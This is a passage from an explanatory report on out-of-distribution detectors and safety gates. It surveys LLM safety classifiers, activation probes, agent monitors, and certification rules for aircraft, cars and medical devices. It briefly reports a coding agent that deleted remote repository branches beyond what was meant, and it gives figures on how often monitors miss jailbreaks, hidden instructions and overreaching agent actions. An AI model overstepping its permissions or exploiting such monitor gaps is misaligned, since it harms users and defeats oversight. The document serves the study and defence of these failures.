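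On the mathematics problems, the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than *E-valuator* (2025) did. E-valuator accumulates evidence over the steps and is also meant to limit false alarms over a whole run, but one version of it exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits on Mistral's solutions. Halfway may be soon enough for a chatbot, because the user has not yet seen the final answer, but an agent may already have deleted a file.

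The guarantee assumes that the calibration answers come from the same distribution as the answers in use. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how a monitor can fail when the distributions differ. The monitor learns only from healthy agent runs and raises an alarm when a run's steps become hard to predict. When Dubey calibrated it on one language model and applied it to another with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. A team that changes the model behind its agent therefore has to refit the monitor, just as the sign reader's makers do after retraining.

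### Anomaly detectors and classifiers of known harms

An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, so in principle it can catch kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted one to about 40,000 safe prompts. Three existing networks turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how closely that list matches those of the safe prompts.

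The table compares one version of it with PolyGuard, a safety classifier. The false alarm rate here is the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, the second of the two FPR95 conventions.

| Harmful prompts from | Anomaly detector: AUROC | PolyGuard: AUROC | Anomaly detector: false alarms | PolyGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.783 | 2.0% | 53.2% |
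| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.867 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.860 | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.807 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.801 | 87.6% | 87.1% |

OffensEval consists of offensive social-media posts, which look very different from instructions to an assistant. A harmful question in everyday wording can lie close to many safe ones, leaving no anomaly for a detector to flag.

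Even the good results may overstate how well the detector detects harmful prompts. The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the reference data, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere, so the detector could score well by distinguishing the sources. A fairer test for OffensEval would include harmless social-media posts. On OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that look risky, two versions of the anomaly detector flagged 22% and 25% of safe prompts, while a small version of Llama Guard flagged 15%.

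Classifiers of known harms fail differently. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared three detectors on several kinds of attack. Two are existing text classifiers, Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2. The third is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input.

| | Llama Guard | PromptGuard 2 | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
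| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a refusal) caught | 28.9% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails or documents caught | 27.4% | 37.3% | 53.1% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard detects the harm it was built for very well but misses nearly three quarters of hidden instructions. A classifier's list of harms can also have gaps. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts that ask for misinformation, and two older Llama Guard models typically flagged fewer than 10% of them. Many of the prompts, such as one about a broad economic trend, don't fit a newer Llama Guard model's harm categories either.

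A team can run both kinds of detector, since the classifier covers named harms and the anomaly detector covers some unnamed ones. Neither is likely to catch a new kind of harm expressed in ordinary wording.

### New datasets, topics and languages

Fomin's main experiment applies the rule of holding out whole families. Fomin trained activation probes on 18 collections totaling 105,000 texts. When training and test texts came from the same collections, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

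The probe's false-alarm rate on business emails from the Enron collection rose too, from 0.8% when its training data included other Enron emails to 17.4% when it included none. At the higher rate, an email assistant would interrupt about one harmless message in six. Detection also depended on the language model. With one held-out collection of hidden instructions, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

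Part of the drop probably comes from how researchers build such benchmarks. Most of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing the collection was usually enough to predict the label. A simple classifier identified a text's collection from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar failure in probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data.

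Testers also need harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set a probe's threshold on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. At that threshold, the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. A security researcher who wants to analyse an attack would find such a gate unusable.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which language models' safeguards often work less well outside English. They can miss harmful text or raise false alarms. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, the newer Llama Guard model flagged fewer than 10% of misinformation prompts in Igbo, but often more than 30–50% in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a non-Latin script alone makes a classifier rate a text as more likely to be unsafe. A single accuracy figure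 per language can hide both kinds of error, so the team should report misses and false alarms separately for each language.

Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, while PolyGuard's ranged from 0.840 to 0.990. But they describe their safe reference text as English and took the safe test prompts from the same source. A detector that flagged every prompt that wasn't in English would also do well in 13 of those tests. They would have to test their detector on harmless German prompts to show that it is safe to use as a gate in German.

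### Detecting unusual activations on approved tasks

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the third reference. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They trained most of their detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could detect the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

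| Task | Mistral 7B: average AUROC | Mistral 7B: best | Llama 3.1 8B: average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Both models had learned to switch between the two ways of answering on these tasks, so there was a real change to detect. The population task also had an unintended shift in how often the correct answer was "true", which makes its results harder to interpret. The "best" columns are optimistic, because a team without labelled anomalies can't know which detector and layer will work best.

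In an earlier version of the data, one name always marked correct answers and another always marked faulty ones. A Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did better on that version for many tasks, probably because it detected the name rather than the change in reasoning. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that such methods may suit low-stakes uses.

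### Long prompts

A gate calibrated on short prompts can fail on long ones even if the harmful request is the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. In the long test prompts, large amounts of code surrounded the request, and the data used to choose thresholds included no such prompts.

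| How the probe combines its scores for each token (a word or part of one) | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

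The averages fail because the surrounding code dilutes the request. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 9,000 to a plain average. Taking the highest scores avoids this, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Training on long prompts solved both problems at 22 times the training cost. The probe in the last row did nearly as well without training on long prompts, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns.

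No probe was best on every shift, and neither was a language model used as the classifier. Kramár and colleagues got a slightly lower error by combining the two: the probe decided clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to the language model. These results are uncertain enough that the order of the best methods could change.

### Alarms that accumulate over an agent's steps

The steps of an agent's task multiply false alarms in the same way as the tokens of a long prompt. If a gate checks every step and has a false-alarm rate f, a harmless task with n independent steps raises at least one alarm with probability

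1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 1% rate and 50 steps, this is about 39%.

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. A gate that reacts to an unusual file format may flag every step that uses the file. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step could interrupt anywhere from 1% of 50-step tasks, if the false alarms covered every step of a few tasks, to 50%, if no task had more than one.

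The team can avoid guessing by calibrating the threshold on the highest OOD score in each task, much as Schirmer and colleagues do with whole answers. Tasks in deployment must then be about as long as those used for calibration. If the steps were independent, a threshold that interrupts 5% of 50-step tasks would interrupt about 19% of 200-step tasks.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a gate of this kind in its coding agent, Claude Code. Its incident log includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches in a code repository. In "auto mode", classifiers, rather than the user, decide whether to approve an action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent sends each tool call through a classifier, and the mode is now the default on several subscription plans.

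Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives Anthropic's own error rates for the gate: a 0.4% false alarm rate on real traffic and a 17% miss rate on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If the 0.4% applies to each tool call and the calls are independent, the gate interrupts about 18% of harmless 50-call tasks. That may be tolerable if the agent can try another approach or ask the user. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

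Extra steps add false alarms more reliably than they reduce misses. If an agent needed three harmful actions to cause damage, and the classifier's misses were independent, the classifier would miss all three only 0.5% of the time. But deleting a database can take one action, and when damage takes several, the classifier may misjudge later actions for the same reason it misjudged the first.

Moving the threshold may not remove the false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four settings. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were for safe runs, and their scores overlapped so much with those of unsafe runs that no cutoff separated the two. They instead rank the alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary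 use, where unsafe runs are likely to be rarer than in a benchmark.

Some monitors predict task failure rather than harm. *Learn then Bet* (2026) stops coding runs that look unlikely to succeed. It saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results from 18.33% to 21.59%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. The smallest test that fits these figures has 120 runs, with the monitor stopping three of the 22 that would have succeeded. With only 22 such runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 32%. Losing some good runs may be acceptable for an agent that fails four times out of five, but not for one that usually succeeds.

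In Dubey's results, an anomaly detector monitoring agent runs from another project had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures when false alarms were limited to 5%, about as many as random alarms would catch. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time for evidence to build up. Monitors of this kind also missed slow drift away from the goal, runs that ended without an answer, and plausible but wrong figures.

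Fixed rules caught some of these failures. A check for missing answers found all seven runs that ended without one. Another set of checks recomputed each total from the data the agent received. These checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms.

Dubey also tested a fallback for failed runs that the checks had flagged. It returned the agent to an earlier step and told it which check had failed. This rescued 45% of those runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same step. Such a fallback suits tasks like these, where the agent only looks things up and calculates, but it can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

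## How aviation, road transport and medicine validate detectors

The sign reader's makers now have a written requirement, a threshold, test results and a fallback. Whoever approves the car will ask how these show that it is safe enough. Makers usually answer with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could be false. Evidence, such as a test report, bears on the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it.

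For example, the makers might claim that the gate misses at most 2% of harmful failures in fog, based on a test in which it caught all 149 harmful failures. They then have to explain why those failures are independent and why the fog in the test resembles fog on the road. A reviewer who doubts either point can accept the test result and still reject the claim.

### A short safety case for the sign reader

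The main claim is that the car makes at most 17 undetected harmful misreadings per million decisions on motorways. This claim depends on six smaller ones.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The makers know which misreadings can cause harm. | Hazard analysis |
| 2 | In each tested family of shifts, the gate stays within its limit on misses. | Tests of the frozen gate on held-out families, with upper confidence limits |
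| 3 | Harmful misreadings from untested shifts are rare enough. | Often only the engineers' judgement |
| 4 | Alarms come in time, and slowing down prevents the harm. | Track tests of the whole car |
| 5 | False alarms do not create a worse hazard. | Ordinary drives with the gate in shadow mode |
| 6 | Steps 1 to 5 stay true after release. | Labelled samples of decisions in use |

Step 3 most often lacks support. A good result in step 2 can't support it, because a detector's miss rate for fog is weak evidence of its miss rate for an unknown sign.

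The makers can still gather evidence for step 3 if they stop relying on the gate in that step. Suppose ordinary signs and the tested families use up 10 of the 17 misreadings in the budget. Untested shifts may then cause at most 7 misreadings per million decisions, assuming the gate misses them all. To show this with 95% confidence, the makers need about 430,000 representative decisions, or 710 hours of driving, without a harmful misreading from an untested shift. They can afford to label that many signs, but the result covers only the roads and seasons the signs come from.

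### Where detection enters development

Hodge and colleagues follow a machine-learning component from its specification to its use on the road. They first describe the system and its environment, which together define the ODD. They then work out how the component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements specific to the component.

Next, the team collects data that should be complete, robust, accurate and balanced. It keeps the verification data away from the people who train the model. Independent testers then look for the limits of the model's performance. If the model fails, the team collects more data or redefines the requirements.

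OOD detection can serve as an acceptance criterion during development, and unusual inputs found then can lead the team to change its data or process. After release, the detector checks whether the assumptions made at design time still hold. Hodge and colleagues also want an update strategy covering what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess the alert and how they fix the cause. The safety case must also cover the detector, since a faulty one can contribute to a hazard.

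Their review cautions that safety claims hold only within the ODD, and that its edge is hard to recognise in a complex environment. It also warns that some of the most useful data may be too dangerous or too expensive to collect. A shift can also start in another part of the vehicle, for instance when one software module outputs a temperature in Celsius and another reads it as Fahrenheit. Testing the detector on stored images would never reveal such a fault, so the team also has to test the assembled car.

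If a fully autonomous car has no limits on where it drives, its ODD is the whole world. A monitor that checks for departures from the ODD would have nothing to flag, so the safety case would depend entirely on the other kinds of monitor.

### What EASA asks of an aircraft's monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the most specific requests for runtime monitoring. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It lists what the applicant, the company seeking approval, should build.

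| Objective | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how confident it is in its output |
| EXP-05 | Check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Check that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Check that its confidence stays within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Supply the results of the last three checks for recording |

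"Range and distribution" in EXP-05 require two different checks. Suppose a landing system's ODD allows any visibility above 800 metres. An image taken in 500-metre visibility is out of range, and a gate can reject it. But if an airline moves its aircraft to a foggy region, visibility may stay above 800 metres on every landing while low visibility becomes five times as common. No single image is then out of range, so the change appears only over many flights.

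None of these objectives sets a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. They call for the ability to monitor but do not require an alarm to block the system's output. An applicant could therefore meet EXP-05 with a detector that only logs alarms, unless the safety assessment requires it to block output.

The applicant also has to show that its data cover the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides this into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they include the possible combinations of conditions, and representative if conditions are as common in the data as the ODD specifies. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes and checking the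 data in each.

The number of boxes grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions, each split into five intervals, give almost 9.8 million boxes, and 47,000 images would leave more than 99% of them empty. *Coverage-Driven Verification* concludes that the literature still lacks a process that meets both of EASA's requirements.

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions and have to let the model learn from examples, but EASA still expects them to write those conditions down. A monitor that checks inputs against the written ODD can't detect a relevant condition that the ODD leaves out, so it doesn't help establish step 3 of the safety case.

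### Rules that are still drafts

EASA's concept paper is guidance, and the documents meant to follow it are unfinished. In November 2025 the agency responded to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

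Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. Such rules are unlikely to set error rates for an image detector, so the details will probably have to come from the second proposal or from industry standards.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation in which the user may be absent. When no user is on board, a gate can't hand over to a pilot, so its designers need to provide a safe automatic action.

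The main industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which sets European standards for aviation electronics, is writing it as a single document with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

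*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls the standards for conventional software insufficient for AI because they assume that developers write the requirements first, whereas much of a learned model's behaviour comes from data.

For now, therefore, a company building a detector has to agree with the authority on what evidence will be enough. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises during certification. It also says the amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the system. A software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

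### Looking inside a landing system

EASA also asks that a system build and monitor its own representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* takes this as a reason to monitor the features inside a neural network, and tries to do so for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. An earlier section described its aim, which is to discard an answer if the features behind it are missing. The method has four steps:

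1. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm finds 512 recurring patterns in these descriptions, called atoms, and rewrites each patch as a combination of at most eight of them.
3. The researchers sort the atoms into "content", such as runway edges and markings, and "style", such as the colours of one satellite service.
4. A small classifier looks at which atoms are active in an image and decides whether enough of the right ones are there.

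The third step compares how often each atom is active in images from four sources, a flight simulator and three providers of aerial views. An atom that responds to runway edges should be active about equally often in all four. The researchers measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the four activity rates divided by their mean. An atom active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches has a value of 0.07, while one active in 38%, 1%, 1% and 0% has a value of 1.6. The researchers count the half of the atoms with the lower values as content.

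The classifier in the last step rejects by default. Its probability that the network can handle the image is

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. The constant b can't be positive and the weights β can't be negative, so each active atom can only count in favour of accepting. An image with no familiar atoms gets no support. Dario and colleagues' model-scope monitor lacked this property, because it had nothing to check when the network found no runway.

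Content atoms accounted for 82% of the network's reliance. The classifier separated acceptable from unacceptable images with an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those 34 were content atoms. Both results are averages over five seeds.

These figures support a narrower claim than the one a landing system needs. The unacceptable images were crops of the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the experiment mostly tested whether the monitor could detect a missing runway. The classifier had trained on crops made in the same way. The experiment did not include fog, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway design as a held-out shift. The results also lack a miss rate at a chosen threshold. If the scores followed the bell curves used earlier for training runs, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean that the monitor misses about 20% of unacceptable images at a 5% false-alarm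 rate.

The experiment also did not test whether the monitor catches inaccurate answers on images that show the runway. Errors above two pixels can throw off the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The median error was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of the test images probably exceeded two. How much a network relies on content atoms doesn't reveal these errors either. A second network, trained from scratch, had a median error of 3.2 pixels but relied on content atoms almost as much, at 80%.

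A reviewer can inspect the monitor by looking at the patches that activate each atom. In a safety case, the monitor could now support the claim that the system detects when the runway is out of view. A claim about dangerous position errors would require testing the monitor on those errors, using airports that the researchers had excluded from every earlier step.

### What the standards for road vehicles leave open

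Three documents matter most for the sign reader. ISO 21448 (2022) sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker must control the known hazardous situations and show that the unknown ones are rare enough. The second task is step 3 of the sign reader's safety case.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses and justifies the criterion for acceptable risk. A runtime monitor is one way to reduce the risk, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate for it.

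ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to learned components. It covers their safety requirements, data and testing, the assurance argument, and measures taken during operation. The maker still has to decide whether a particular component needs an OOD detector and how good the detector must be. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

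UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists topics that a developer's safety case must address and calls for an assessment by someone independent of the developers. It does not set a pass mark for road safety or prescribe a particular detector. A safety case can therefore be acceptable with a weak detector if the car is safe without it. The case can also fail despite a strong detector if it relies on the detector's performance under shifts that nobody tested.

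All three are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Approval laws differ between countries. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-based medical devices before they are sold. It weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so the error rate it accepts depends on how the device is used. Missing a stroke does more harm than missing a sprain, and a device that advises a specialist may need less evidence than one that decides alone.

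The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers test on data kept separate from the development data and report results for relevant patient groups. It also discusses plans for monitoring performance after release, because a hospital's patients, scanners and procedures may change. It does not set a miss rate for OOD detectors.

Separate guidance covers a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes future changes to the model, how it will test each one and how each could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one. As with the approval of a training recipe, the plan should include tests of the retrained model's detector as well as its diagnostic accuracy.

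FDA guidance gives non-binding recommendations, but device makers must follow the laws and regulations behind it. For example, they must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

### Eight detectors on brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) tested whether detectors flag faulty recordings and whether flagging them improves the diagnosis. The main dataset came from more than 2,300 people whose recordings neurologists had labelled normal or abnormal. A second dataset covered 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia.

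The researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments and made altered copies of the test segments. The alterations imitated mistakes that can happen in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate, swapped electrodes, a different reference electrode or the wrong filter. Each altered segment had an unaltered original, so any difference in results between the two came from the alteration.

Four of the eight detectors, including the softmax and energy scores, used the classifier that made the diagnosis. The other four used a generative model trained on EEG recordings without diagnoses. The table gives AUROCs for six of the eight detectors on the larger collection.

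| Alteration | Softmax | Energy | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two electrodes swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Reference moved to the top of the head | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Slow activity below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
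| Fast activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The classifier's scores mostly performed close to chance. The plain likelihood score flags recordings to which the generative model assigns a low likelihood, and it failed almost completely on the last row. An AUROC of 0.016 means the model assigned nearly every filtered segment a higher likelihood than an ordinary one, probably because filtering makes a signal smoother and easier to predict.

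Typicality corrects for this by flagging segments whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. DoSE combines the likelihood with two related measurements. The generative model turns random noise into an EEG segment, and SITN ("Signal in the Noise") runs it backwards to turn a segment into noise. If the result doesn't look like the noise used in training, the segment is probably unusual.

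SITN was the best detector for every alteration in this collection and in most of the tests on the second one. It was still weak on the mildest filter, with an AUROC of 0.604. Whether that matters depends on how much the filter harms the diagnosis.

### From detection to diagnosis

Changing the sampling rate harmed the diagnosis. The classifier was right on 80.5% of ordinary segments but, by calculation from the published results, on only about 54.5% of the altered ones, not far above chance. Bomatter and Gouk added two gates. One rejected segments with a high SITN score, using a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The other rejected segments whose estimated chance of a correct answer, based on the softmax probability adjusted on held-out data, was below 60%.

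| Gate | Ordinary segments: accepted | Ordinary segments: accuracy | Half altered: accepted | Half altered: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

By these figures, SITN accepted only about 0.5% of the altered segments. The softmax gate accepted about 90% of them, slightly more than the 88% of ordinary segments it accepted. On ordinary segments, the softmax gate was more useful because it removed some of the difficult cases, while SITN hardly improved accuracy.

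Bomatter and Gouk take this as support for the argument by Li, Lu and colleagues that a classifier's uncertainty does not measure how unusual an input is. The results also fit Guérin and colleagues' call to judge a gate by the errors it stops, since the two scores stopped different errors. The classifier's accuracy also fell among the segments with the highest softmax confidence, so a gate based on softmax confidence would have let those errors through.

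Even with both gates, a doctor would still have much to check. On ordinary segments, the gates cut the share of all segments that were accepted and wrong from 19.5% to 13.8%, but almost one in six accepted segments was still wrong. The gates also rejected about 9% of the segments that the classifier had judged correctly.

The false-alarm rate was 1.5%, against a target of 1%. A 20-minute recording contains 600 segments, so the gate would flag about nine of them. If a single flag were enough to send the whole recording to a specialist, most patients' recordings would probably be sent. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per recording, just as the makers of the sign reader would have to use the rate per drive.

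A simple check of the recording's settings might catch a wrong sampling rate without any learned detector. Shifts that no such check covers, such as a hospital with different patients, are harder to catch. Bomatter and Gouk did not test these as OOD inputs, because differences between individuals make it hard to say when two groups' recordings really differ. They also helped develop SITN, so a test by other researchers would make its lead more convincing.

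### How the fields differ

| Question | Aviation | Road vehicles | Medicine in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tolerable rate of harm? | The regulator, according to severity | Mostly the maker, who has to justify it | The FDA judges each device's benefits and risks |
| Do the documents above demand a numerical miss rate for the detector? | No | No | No |
| How independent are the testers? | More independent for more critical functions | UL 4600 asks for an independent assessor | The maker usually runs the tests, and the FDA reviews them |
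| What does the maker watch after release? | Deviations, trends and drift in the inputs | Field data and indicators tied to the safety case | Injuries, malfunctions and, under the draft guidance, performance |

Aviation comes closest to giving developers a numerical target for a detector. But its limits on failure probability per flight hour apply to a whole function, so the team has to calculate what they mean for the detector. The figures also come from the FAA's advisory material, not the regulation itself, which requires the most severe failures to be "extremely improbable".

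Independent testing also means different things in different fields. For conventional aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to verify many items whose failure could be catastrophic. Medical device makers can meet a request for independent data even when their own staff run the test. An outside tester may find more faults, but adds little if they test only the shifts that the developers listed. The people who approve a gate should therefore ask who chose the held-out families of shifts, as well as who ran the detector on them.

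An applicant could use the landing monitor or SITN as evidence, but would have to show the authority that it works on the applicant's own system. The research results have no regulatory standing of their own, even when a journal or conference has accepted them.

### Duties after release

EASA's concept paper gives the clearest account of what to record. The system should record whenever the AI is running, and capture enough data to detect deviations from expected behaviour, determine when they occurred and how severe they were, and reconstruct the inputs and outputs around them. The data should also let engineers follow trends over longer periods.

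Continuous recording lets people search the accepted images for misses later, which would be impossible if the car stored only flagged images. EASA distinguishes three uses of the data: the airline checks that its operations are safe, the applicant looks for problems such as drift in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. The applicant needs data from ordinary flights, so a crash recorder that only investigators open would not be enough.

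UL 4600 connects such data to the safety case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits. Crossing a limit casts doubt on a particular claim. For the sign reader, the makers could label 100,000 randomly chosen decisions a month. At the budgeted rate of 17 undetected harmful misreadings per million, they would expect 1.7 in the sample. If the misreadings are independent, five or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so the makers could set the limit at five.

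This indicator reacts slowly. If the true rate tripled, the sample would reach the limit in about 58% of months, so the makers might need two or three months to notice. A sudden change, such as a new sign design across a whole country, requires a faster signal. The gate's alarm rate can provide one if the gate flags the new signs as unusual. Otherwise, the makers depend on labelled samples, drivers' reports and notice from the road authority.

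The safety case should also say in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its limit. The makers might lower the threshold, restrict the ODD or switch the sign reader off until they find the cause. Hodge and colleagues consider that evidence of a violated requirement would invalidate the safety case, so the car should not keep operating under the old approval while the engineers investigate.
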